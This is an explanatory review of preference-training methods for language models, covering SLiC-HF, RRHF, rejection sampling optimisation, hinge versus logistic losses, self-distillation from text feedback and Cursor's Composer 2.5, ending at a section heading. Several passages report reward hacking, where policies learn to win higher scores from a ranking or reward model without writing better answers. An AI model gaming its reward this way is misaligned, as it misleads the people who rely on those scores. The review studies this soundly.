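Training on only the best samples is known as rejection sampling. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods of preference training, and lists Llama 2's chat models among those that used it. In this experiment, rejection sampling used the same sampling procedure and ranking model as SLiC-HF in the last row of the table. SLiC-HF also learned from the losing summaries, and its win rate was 21 points higher. Its summaries were also about ten words longer, so better content may not account for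 the whole gain.

The choice of target for the SFT term made little difference. The win rate was 86.2% with the original posters' summaries and 85.5% with the model's own best samples, so the method does not need human-written targets at this stage. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 barely helped, but an 11-billion-parameter policy reached a win rate of 96.1%.

These win rates overstate the quality of the summaries. The ranking model that scored them had also labelled the training pairs for the last row and selected the samples for one of the SFT runs. A policy that learned the ranking model's mistakes would score well for repeating them. The ranking model was also fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the largest policy.

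The human evaluation is therefore more important. For each of 100 posts, three raters compared four summaries. They chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best for 73% of posts and the original poster's for 13%. The SFT model and the model with more SFT on its best samples got 5% each, and the remaining 4% were ties. Average quality on a five-point scale was 3.82 for SLiC-HF and 3.32 for the runner-up. Even with only 100 posts, this is a clear win over supervised training. The raters also marked the SLiC-HF summaries as factual slightly more often, 96.6% against 94.9% for both SFT models, but the difference is only about five judgements.

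### The comparison with PPO

Zhao and colleagues did not train a PPO model because they considered PPO too difficult to reproduce well. Instead, they asked raters to compare their model's summaries with stored summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model. They also had raters compare summaries from the two SFT models.

| Google model | OpenAI model | Raters' preference | Average words |
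|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56–44 | 23.7 and 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF with the reward model | PPO | 56–44 | 38.4 and 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF with the ranking model | PPO | 66–34 | 36.9 and 33.0 |

Only the 66–34 result is statistically significant. When it used the reward model, SLiC-HF led PPO by the same margin as Google's SFT model had led OpenAI's before preference training. Neither lead is significant, and together they don't suggest that SLiC-HF improved its starting model more than PPO improved its own.

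The ranking model gave the better result, which fits the argument that pairwise judgements lose less information. But this result doesn't separate the effect of the training algorithm from that of the judge, since a PPO run could also benefit from a better source of reward. SLiC-HF's summaries were also about four to five words longer than PPO's, and when the researchers compared summaries of similar relative length, the two methods performed about equally well.

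OpenAI's policy had almost eight times as many parameters as Google's and a different architecture, while Google's 11-billion-parameter ranking model was nearly twice the size of OpenAI's reward model. Matching PPO with such a small policy was a notable practical result, but these differences make the comparison a weak test of the two algorithms.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a more controlled test of DPO on the same task, training DPO and PPO from the same SFT model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to those written by the original posters about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. SLiC-HF's developers published no such comparison in their first paper in 2023 or in the follow-up later that year. In the follow-up, they wrote that they lacked expertise in RLHF.

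### Memory and sampling

Much of the case for SLiC-HF is that it needs less compute and memory than PPO. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the PPO set-up of Stiennon and colleagues, using $p$ for the number of parameters in the policy.

| | PPO | Sample-and-rank | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models needed | Reward, value, SFT | Ranking | None |
| Parameters in memory during training | $4p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
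| Parameters updated at each step | $2p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Answers sampled | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Answers that can be sampled in parallel | One batch | The whole training set | None needed |

PPO and SLiC-HF sample a similar number of summaries, but on different schedules. PPO has to finish updating the policy before it can sample the next batch of 512. SLiC-HF takes all its samples from the fixed SFT model, so many machines can generate them at once, and the ranking model can label them before training begins. SLiC-HF can also process each post once and reuse the result for all eight of its summaries.

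The figure of $p$ excludes the ranking model, which had 14 times as many parameters as the main policy. The ranking model also had to be trained and run, although it didn't have to share memory with the policy during the policy's training.

Since 2023, reinforcement learning has lost much of its memory disadvantage. RLOO and GRPO reduce memory use from $4p$ to about $3p$, and a run with automatic checks and no KL penalty needs only the policy and the copies of it that generate answers.

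The difference in sampling remains. When SLiC-HF's developers later generated 64 answers per prompt, sampling and ranking together took less than 10% of the total training time. In the Olmo 3 run, by contrast, generating answers was the bottleneck.

### RRHF

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a very similar method a month before SLiC-HF. It ranks several answers to each prompt and sums a hinge loss over all the pairs. The loss has no margin, so a pair stops contributing once the better answer is at least as likely as the worse one. The method also divides each log-likelihood by the answer's length, so long answers don't start at a disadvantage. A second term trains the model on the highest-ranked answer with the usual SFT loss.

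RRHF can use answers from the model itself, from other models such as ChatGPT, or from people. When used to train the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on Anthropic's dialogue data, RRHF and PPO reached the same average reward of −1.03. A different sampling method raised RRHF's reward to −0.96. Human evaluators rated RRHF and PPO about equally, with 27 wins for RRHF, 25 for PPO and 48 ties.

The best of four samples from the untrained Alpaca scored −0.97 on average, close to the trained model's score for a single answer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method teaches a model to match the best of the answers in its training data. If so, the quality of those answers limits how much ranking can improve the model.

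### Adding a reference model

All six of SLiC-HF's authors, with one new colleague, revised the method later in 2023. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, changed the loss to resemble DPO's. With $\rho(y)$ again standing for the ratio of policy to reference probability, the *reference-normalised hinge loss* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge-norm}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

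The normalised loss measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, whereas the original loss measures which answer is more likely. In the three-answer example, the reference model makes C one-sixth as likely as A. With β = 1, the new loss reaches zero once that ratio has grown 2.72-fold, to 0.45. A is then still more than twice as likely as C, so a policy can satisfy this loss without being calibrated in the original sense. With β = 0.5, the required ratio is 1.23, which makes C more likely than A. Normalising also removes most of the disadvantage of long answers, because the reference model gives them low likelihoods too.

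The second change concerned the source of the pairs. DPO's theory is about the optimal policy, so Liu and colleagues wanted to train on answers from that policy instead of the SFT model. *Statistical rejection sampling* can approximate this without reinforcement learning. It draws an answer from the SFT model and keeps it with probability

$$e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the answer's reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates.

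In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the procedure always keeps C, keeps B 45% of the time and keeps A 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the SFT probabilities and rescaling gives 0.387 for A, 0.352 for B and 0.261 for C, which is exactly the optimum from the opening section. With a very small β, the procedure would keep only the best answer, as in ordinary rejection sampling, which the researchers think relies too heavily on the reward model. In their experiments, they used the procedure to select eight of 64 answers, then paired them and used a ranking model to label the pairs. They call the full method Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO).

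They tested three losses with three sources of pairs, again using a 770-million-parameter T5 policy. This time a separate model, Google's PaLM 2-L, compared the policy's outputs with the reference answers. The table gives the policy's win rate in percent.

| Task and loss | Human comparisons | Samples from the SFT model | Samples after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, original hinge | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
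| Reddit, normalised hinge | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Reddit, DPO loss | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| Dialogue, original hinge | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| Dialogue, normalised hinge | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| Dialogue, DPO loss | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |

The separate judge's results confirm that the first paper's win rates were inflated. On Reddit posts, the original hinge loss with SFT samples had a win rate of 90.2% according to the ranking model but 67.3% according to PaLM 2-L. The original hinge loss scored higher than the other two losses with the ranking model but lower with PaLM 2-L. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy had learned to get higher scores from the ranking model without writing better summaries.

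The row for the original hinge does not exactly replicate SLiC-HF. Liu and colleagues left out the SFT term, replaced the tournament with a single round of comparisons, and by default used settings equivalent to a margin of 20, where the first paper used 1. A larger margin pushes pairs apart for longer, so it may have contributed to the reward hacking.

On dialogue, the source of the pairs mattered much more than the loss. The direct variants did poorly with all three losses, and using the SFT model's own samples raised the win rate by 13 to 16 points. Human raters also preferred the models trained on SFT samples to the direct ones on dialogue, but on Reddit they chose the direct models' summaries 21% of the time and those from models trained on SFT samples only 10 or 11%. Rejection sampling came first in every human comparison, with 46 to 48% on Reddit. Ranking plain SFT samples is therefore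 not always better than using human comparisons directly.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) gives another reason to train a separate preference model. Iterative versions of DPO, which repeatedly collect new pairs, usually do better than a single offline run. In controlled experiments, Zhang finds that the separate preference model in these procedures is a key reason. Zhang's method stays offline, training a preference model first and then transferring what it has learned to the policy.

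Results conflict on how much the SFT term matters. In the 2022 SLiC paper, about 85% of the improvement remained without it. Liu and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 500, and the win rate with PaLM 2-L as judge stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. But in the BRIO experiments, a model trained with the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, only score them. Choosing the best checkpoint with a ranking model, as Liu and colleagues did, may partly replace the SFT term by stopping before the text deteriorates.

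### Hinge, logistic and squared losses

Once the hinge loss compares both answers with a reference model, it differs from DPO only in the shape of a curve. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, build a whole family of methods on this observation. They treat each preference pair as a yes-or-no classification problem and apply loss functions that statisticians have used for decades. Writing $z = \beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]$ for the scaled gap between the answers, three of these are

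- hinge, from support vector machines: $\max(0,\, 1 - z)$
- logistic, used by DPO: $\log(1 + e^{-z})$
- squared, used by Identity Preference Optimization (IPO): $(z - 1)^2$

The curves respond differently to disagreement among judges. The table shows the gap $z$ that minimises the average loss when many people compare the same two answers and training can set $z$ freely.

| Judges who prefer the first answer | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
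|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1 or more | No limit | 1 |

The hinge loss produces the same gap whether a bare majority of judges or nearly all of them prefer an output. While $z$ is between −1 and 1, the loss averaged over the judges falls linearly towards the majority's choice, so the minimum is always at the margin. This is a weakness when the strength of a preference matters. With the other two losses, the gap better reflects how many judges agree, but the logistic loss has no minimum when they all do.

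That last case is common because a typical dataset has only one judgement of each pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. Azar and colleagues designed IPO partly for this reason. As Winata and colleagues explain, IPO also avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption behind DPO, and in a small synthetic experiment DPO overfitted but IPO did not. Tang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three answers in a fixed order. The logistic loss kept increasing the probability of the best answer, while the hinge and squared losses held the policy closer to the reference model. They add that real preferences are almost never so certain, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well when preferences are less certain.

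In practice, the shape of the curve made little difference to summary quality. Tang and colleagues used a preference model with 11 billion parameters as the true judge and trained policies with each loss at many values of β. The losses reached similar best win rates at similar distances from the reference model, but the best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for the hinge and logistic losses. The losses also performed about equally well with a suitable β when PaLM 2 judged the summaries. A comparison that gives every method the same β could therefore favour one of them by accident.

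These experiments do not cover the original SLiC-HF loss, which has no reference model. Tang and colleagues label their hinge loss "SLiC" but note that they leave out its supervised term. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the change from the 2023 loss to the normalised one, then call the new version "the SLiC loss". Two researchers co-wrote both that paper and SLiC-HF. Later results reported for "SLiC" may therefore concern a loss closely related to DPO's, with no SFT term and no ranking of the model's own samples.

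## The case for using feedback in words inside online training

When a program crashes, the computer reports the type of error, the line that caused it and the input it was processing, but a reinforcement learning algorithm usually receives only a reward of zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that this loss of information, rather than reinforcement learning itself, holds current methods back. They keep the cycle of sampling, judging and updating, but use the full text of the feedback to work out which parts of an answer should change.

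Chain of Hindsight and the feedback-conditional policy use feedback in the prompt to describe the answer the model should write. The online methods of 2025 and 2026 use it to give the model information about an earlier attempt. A capable model that reads "this crashes when the list is empty" can usually write a better program, and the goal is to train it to write that program without the comment.

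### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In *self-distillation* the two are the same model, and the teacher simply has extra information in its prompt. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
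2. The environment returns feedback on each answer, such as an error message or a failed test. If another answer in the group succeeded, that answer can also serve as feedback.
3. The training program adds the feedback to the prompt, along with an instruction to solve the question correctly. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It runs the original answer through the model again and records the probability that each token has now.
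4. Training makes a token more likely if the feedback raised its probability, and less likely if the feedback lowered it.

With $x$ for the question, $f$ for the feedback and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the user replies "Don't include n." The probabilities in the table are invented. In its GRPO row, this answer is one of a group of four, and one of the other three earned a reward of 1 while the rest earned 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The row leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

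| | `range(` | `1, n` | `+ 1` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the feedback | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Probability with the feedback | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| SDPO advantage | 0 | −0.05 | −2.77 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

GRPO penalizes the whole answer, including the parts that were right. SDPO puts nearly all the penalty on the "+ 1". It doesn't penalize the closing bracket, because that is the correct next token once the model has written "+ 1".

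SDPO also calculates advantages for tokens the model could have written instead. If the feedback raises the probability of closing the bracket straight after `n` from 0.15 to 0.90, that choice gets an advantage of +1.79. Doing this for all possible tokens amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the student's predictions to the teacher's at every position. Unlike GRPO, SDPO could still learn from the comment if all four answers had failed.

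The extra pass through the model adds little time, since scoring existing text is much faster than generating it. Training is less stable if the teacher changes as quickly as the student. In a programming test, the best accuracy was 36.1% with such a teacher, 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start of training, and 49.3% to 50.6% with a teacher that followed the student slowly.

### Results on checkable answers

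The main programming test used 131 recent contest problems from version 6 of LiveCodeBench. The model, Qwen3-8B, received error messages and failed test cases like those on a practice website. SDPO raised the model's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

These figures do not measure success on new problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the model was tested on the same 131 problems it trained on, although the evaluation added hidden test cases. GRPO had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two algorithms is fair. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% without this practice, so comparing it with the trained model is unfair.

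SDPO did not beat GRPO when it used only error messages. After 60 training steps, SDPO reached 39.9% with only error messages, 42.6% with only correct answers from the same group, and 48.3% with both. In another test, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer received the same number. This version did worse than full SDPO but beat GRPO. A single number per answer can therefore be useful if it reflects the content of the feedback, and part of GRPO's weakness is that its number depends only on whether the answer succeeded.

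SDPO can also work when the environment returns only a score, because correct answers can serve as feedback for failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on science questions and on choosing the right call to a software tool. They report that the best accuracy within five hours of training averaged 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | Qwen3-8B: SDPO | Olmo 3 7B: GRPO | Olmo 3 7B: SDPO |
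|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

GRPO did better on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo 3. Much of SDPO's average lead comes from Olmo 3's chemistry result, and over the other nine comparisons the lead is only about one point. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which did not seem to hurt its results on these tasks.

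SDPO depends on how well a model can use feedback. Its improvement over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but it did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

A model that has read feedback can be a useful teacher even if it still can't solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine problems it almost never solved, with feedback from every failure. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. For most of the hard problems in this experiment, the model's first answers after reading feedback were all wrong. The feedback could still improve individual tokens, and these improvements accumulated over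 many updates.

### Learning from a user's next message

All of those tests used a program or an answer key to decide what was correct. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026), by some of the same researchers, applies SDPO to ordinary conversation, with the user's next message as the feedback. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in the prompt, the words after "YES" become less likely, so training discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing.

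The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. The researchers used 14,000 conversations from a subset that others had selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models in this experiment learned from other models' answers rather than their own.

| Model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
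|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 46.1 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 51.9 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 34.3 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4 | 51.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The hard prompts come from ArenaHard and are mainly about mathematics and programming. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse on the hard prompts. The other models improved less on AlpacaEval but did not get worse on the hard prompts. With randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the hard prompts.

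Imitating GPT's replies does not explain the gains. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on those replies with SFT, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. But they did not compare SDPO with DPO or a reward model trained on the same conversations, so the experiment shows that users' messages contain a usable signal, but not that SDPO is the best way to use it. Although the messages came from real people, language models judged the results.

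The researchers also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners, and Qwen3-4B was trained on its reactions. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences were reversed, the style of the model's summaries soon reversed too. Qwen3-8B also judged the summaries and was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so these win rates measure only style.

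### The link to a hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect this method to RLHF's aim of maximising a reward. Let $o$ be the user's next message. They assume that the user chooses it with probability

$$p(o \mid x, y) = \frac{p(o \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)}$$

where $p(o \mid x)$ is the probability of the message before the answer is known, and $r(x,y,o)$ is the user's hidden reward. They also assume that the model responds to the message as Bayes' rule requires:

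$$\pi(y \mid x, o) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\; p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

Dividing by $\pi(y \mid x)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = r(x,y,o) - \log Z(x,y)$$

The left side is the sum of SDPO's token advantages. The right side, averaged over the messages the user might send, becomes the answer's hidden reward, $r(x,y)$, minus a normalising term. Under these assumptions, raising the log-ratio raises the hidden reward, up to that term.

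The $Z(x,y)$ term is a serious qualification because, unlike $Z(x)$ in the RLHF optimum, it depends on the answer. The answer with the highest log-ratio therefore need not have the highest reward.

The Bayesian assumption also fits poorly with how the method works in practice. Suppose answers to some prompt draw a complaint 40% of the time on average, but one bad answer does so 80% of the time. Bayes' rule makes the bad answer twice as likely once we know that the user complained. Its log-ratio is then +0.69, so training would reinforce it. Real models tend to make the bad answer less likely, because they are prompted to use the message as guidance and so avoid whatever the user objected to. SDPO relies on that ability to follow instructions, which the derivation leaves out.

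### Training on a second attempt

Another way to use a comment is to let the model try again and learn from the new answer. Scheurer and colleagues did this once, with comments from people, and then trained on the best rewrites. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, repeat the process throughout training. A critic comments on the model's first attempt, the model writes a second attempt $y'$, and the update follows

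$$\big(R(x,y') - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)$$

This is the REINFORCE update applied to an answer the model wrote after seeing the comment. The prompt in $\pi(y' \mid x)$ doesn't include the comment, so the model learns to give the improved answer straight away.

The baseline $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts succeeds and all four second attempts do. If the program compared the second attempts with each other, as GRPO would, each would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from its best answers. With the first attempts as the baseline, $b = 0.25$ and each second attempt has an advantage of 0.75. Song and colleagues also tried using probability ratios to correct for the change of prompt, but this made training unstable.

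Their other method uses ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the model to predict what the critic will write about its answer. The extra loss is $-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$ for a comment $c$. The model can learn from the comments even when every attempt fails. After training, it can also criticise and revise its own answers, though the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the critic was Qwen3-235B. The table shows results for a single attempt without feedback. The first three rows are percentages, and the last two are scores out of 10 from a language model.

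| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Learning from second attempts | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

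The gains were largest on puzzles and stories, where the test resembled the training data, and smaller elsewhere. GRPO with two attempts used the same critic but improved the first attempt no more than ordinary GRPO did on these puzzles. Putting comments in the conversation was therefore not enough, and the model needed a loss that used the comments to improve the first attempt. Telling the model only whether its answer was right or wrong, instead of giving it comments, also gave worse results.

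However, the critic had almost 30 times as many parameters as the learner. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from the larger model, which GRPO with a single attempt didn't use. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if the critic were the same size as the learner.

### Critique-GRPO

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that question. Its method, Critique-GRPO, first appeared in 2025 and has the model make second attempts only when every first attempt at a problem has failed. It adds some of the revised answers to the group, preferring correct ones, and trains on the whole group with GRPO. A modified loss gives more weight to tokens in the revised answers to which the model currently assigns low probability.

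The method grew out of a test on the 29% of training questions that Qwen2.5-7B still failed in all four attempts after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Telling the model that its answer was wrong led to a correct revision for 7% of these questions, and giving it the right final answer as well didn't help. A step-by-step critique led to a correct revision for 55%.

Critique-GRPO with critiques from GPT-4o averaged 47.1% with Qwen2.5-7B and 68.3% with Qwen3-8B on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. An improved version of GRPO averaged 42.7% and 64.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, about 2.8 points of the 4.4-point gain come from AMC 2023, a competition set with only 40 questions. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, so the gain did not depend on a stronger critic, at least for this model.

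The contribution of the words themselves is harder to measure. Starting from GRPO without a KL penalty, adding one revised answer at random raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by only 0.6 points. Choosing the better revisions added 0.7, and the modified loss added 3.1. That loss acts on the revised answers, so its benefit depends partly on having good ones. A more direct comparison changes only the critique. With the full method, a bare "incorrect" gave 44.6% and the step-by-step critique gave 47.1%, so by that measure the content of the critique added about 2.5 points.

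### Comments that update the reward model

SDPO and the second-attempt methods use comments to change the policy directly. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use comments to improve the reward model, and the policy then learns from an ordinary score. Their method is meant for tasks where no program can check the answer and the few experts who can judge it have little time.

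In the experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model served as the expert. A copy of the model being trained stood in for the expert as a *proxy* and scored most of the answers. The policy trained against the proxy for a few hundred steps. The expert then commented on a sample of new answers, the researchers updated the proxy, and training continued.

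Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement they got when the expert scored every answer. For stories, the unchanged proxy recovered 8% of that improvement. Rewriting the proxy's instructions based on the comments recovered up to 35% with a fiftieth of the expert's judgements. Fine-tuning the proxy on the comments recovered about 80% with as little as a twentieth of the judgements, and all of it with a third. For research plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole improvement with a tenth of the judgements, but rewriting the instructions did no better than the unchanged proxy, which recovered 39%.

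They also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the most expensive version of their method. The policy learned to exploit this model within 200 steps of every update, but took much longer to exploit proxies trained on the expert's full reasoning. A proxy trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

This is good evidence that comments contain useful information that scores leave out. But the reward model trained on scores output a number directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning before giving a grade, and that difference alone might make it harder to exploit. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their tasks are much closer to human preferences than mathematics is, but no person judged the stories or the plans.

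### When the teacher knows too much

Self-distillation assumes that a student should imitate a teacher with more information. This can go wrong if the student will never have that information. A person who has seen the solution to a hard problem can explain it in a few confident lines, but a person who hasn't needs to try ideas, notice mistakes and go back.

Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used SDPO on mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and gave the teacher a full solution to each problem. On the AIME 2024 competition, which was not in the training data, accuracy fell by about 40%. GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Giving the teacher a shorter solution, without the reasoning that led to it, made the drop smaller, but the model was still worse than before training.

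Kim and colleagues traced the fall in accuracy to missing expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". On a set of 100 problems, the model used about 180 of these per answer when working without the solution and about 9 when it was given the solution. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its AIME score fell only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, after training on answers written without the solution, but it fell to 20.2% after training on answers written with it. Penalising words of doubt during GRPO also lowered accuracy, though by less than SDPO did, which suggests that losing these words is one cause of the fall.

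Short answers may have worked well in chemistry because a model has less need to express doubt on familiar problems. Kim and colleagues count only six main types of problem in the chemistry data, and the programming test used the same problems for training and evaluation. In mathematics, SDPO quickly reached high scores on its training problems when there were up to 128 of them, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On new competition problems, it remained below the untrained model even when trained on the full set of 14,000 problems.

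Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, question whether the student learns much from the extra information. They studied a close relative of SDPO in which a frozen teacher sees a reference solution. Three Qwen3 models averaged 53.5% on competition mathematics before training. When the teacher used Qwen's "thinking" mode and the student did not, training raised the average to 56.2%. Without the solution in the teacher's prompt, training still raised it to 55.4%, so most of the small gain came from the difference in mode. When both used thinking mode, accuracy fell to 50.7%. They found some gains with particular models and short training answers, but longer training generally made performance worse.

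*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* identifies a problem with SDPO's loss itself. Training the student to match the teacher under the divergences SDPO uses can make worse actions more likely, even when the teacher earns a higher reward than the student. The paper instead proposes training the student with cross-entropy on the teacher's predictions, while accounting for how early choices affect later disagreements. In theory, this guarantees that each update improves the policy.

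The failures in mathematics involved complete solutions, which reveal far more than an error message or a short comment, so they don't show that criticism in words has the same effect. But a comment can also contain information that the model could not have known. If a user mentions in a second message that a program has to run on Windows, the teacher will favour Windows commands, and the student may learn to choose them even when the request doesn't call for them.

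Comments can also be wrong. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may not learn from misleading feedback, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. SDPO cannot tell such feedback from an honest correction. A user who insists that a correct answer is mistaken sends much the same signal as one who has found a real error, and the reversal experiment shows how quickly a model can follow a single user. Neither group tested the method against hostile users. A reward model can also learn from bad judgements, but its developers can at least check it before training the policy.

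### Composer 2.5

At least one commercial product uses this kind of training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model for programming agents that the company built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) identifies the method as self-distillation.

A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and a single bad call barely affects the final reward. Suppose Cursor's model, Composer, tries to call a tool that doesn't exist. The training program goes back to that point and inserts a short hint listing the available tools. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely, and the program then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint. Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as to tool errors.

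This correction applies only to the turn with the mistake, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole task. The design limits how much the model can learn from information it won't have later, and a list of tools reveals far less than a complete solution. However, Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version and made other changes to training. Its announcement doesn't separate the effect of the hints from that of these changes, so it shows that the method is practical at this scale but not how much it helps.

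Cursor describes a more conventional system for feedback from its own users. The system converts their reactions into rewards and updates Composer with reinforcement learning. A full cycle, including tests for regressions, takes about five hours.

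## Does the model need to learn from its own fresh answers?

PPO differs from an offline method such as DPO because it uses a reinforcement learning algorithm and trains on answers the model has just written. When PPO does better, either difference could be the reason. Researchers have separated them by training with direct losses, including the hinge loss, on fresh answers. If a direct loss then does as well as reinforcement learning, PPO's advantage comes from the fresh answers.

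### One loss, two sources of answers

Tang and colleagues kept the loss fixed and varied only the source of the answers. They used the squared loss of IPO, because PPO has no natural offline form. They treated an 11-billion-parameter preference model, trained on human comparisons, as the true judge and used it to relabel the original pairs. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. In the online runs, they trained a second preference model, the same size as the policy, on the pairs and used it to judge the policy's fresh answers throughout training. Both kinds of run therefore started from the same information.

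The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, a measure of how far each policy had moved from its starting point. They used four datasets, covering Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena conversations. At a given distance, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

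The tuning favoured the offline runs, since the researchers pooled results from many offline settings but used one fixed setting online. However, no people judged the answers, and the test prompts came from the training data. The comparison also leaves out the extra computation that online training needs.

### Five explanations for the gap

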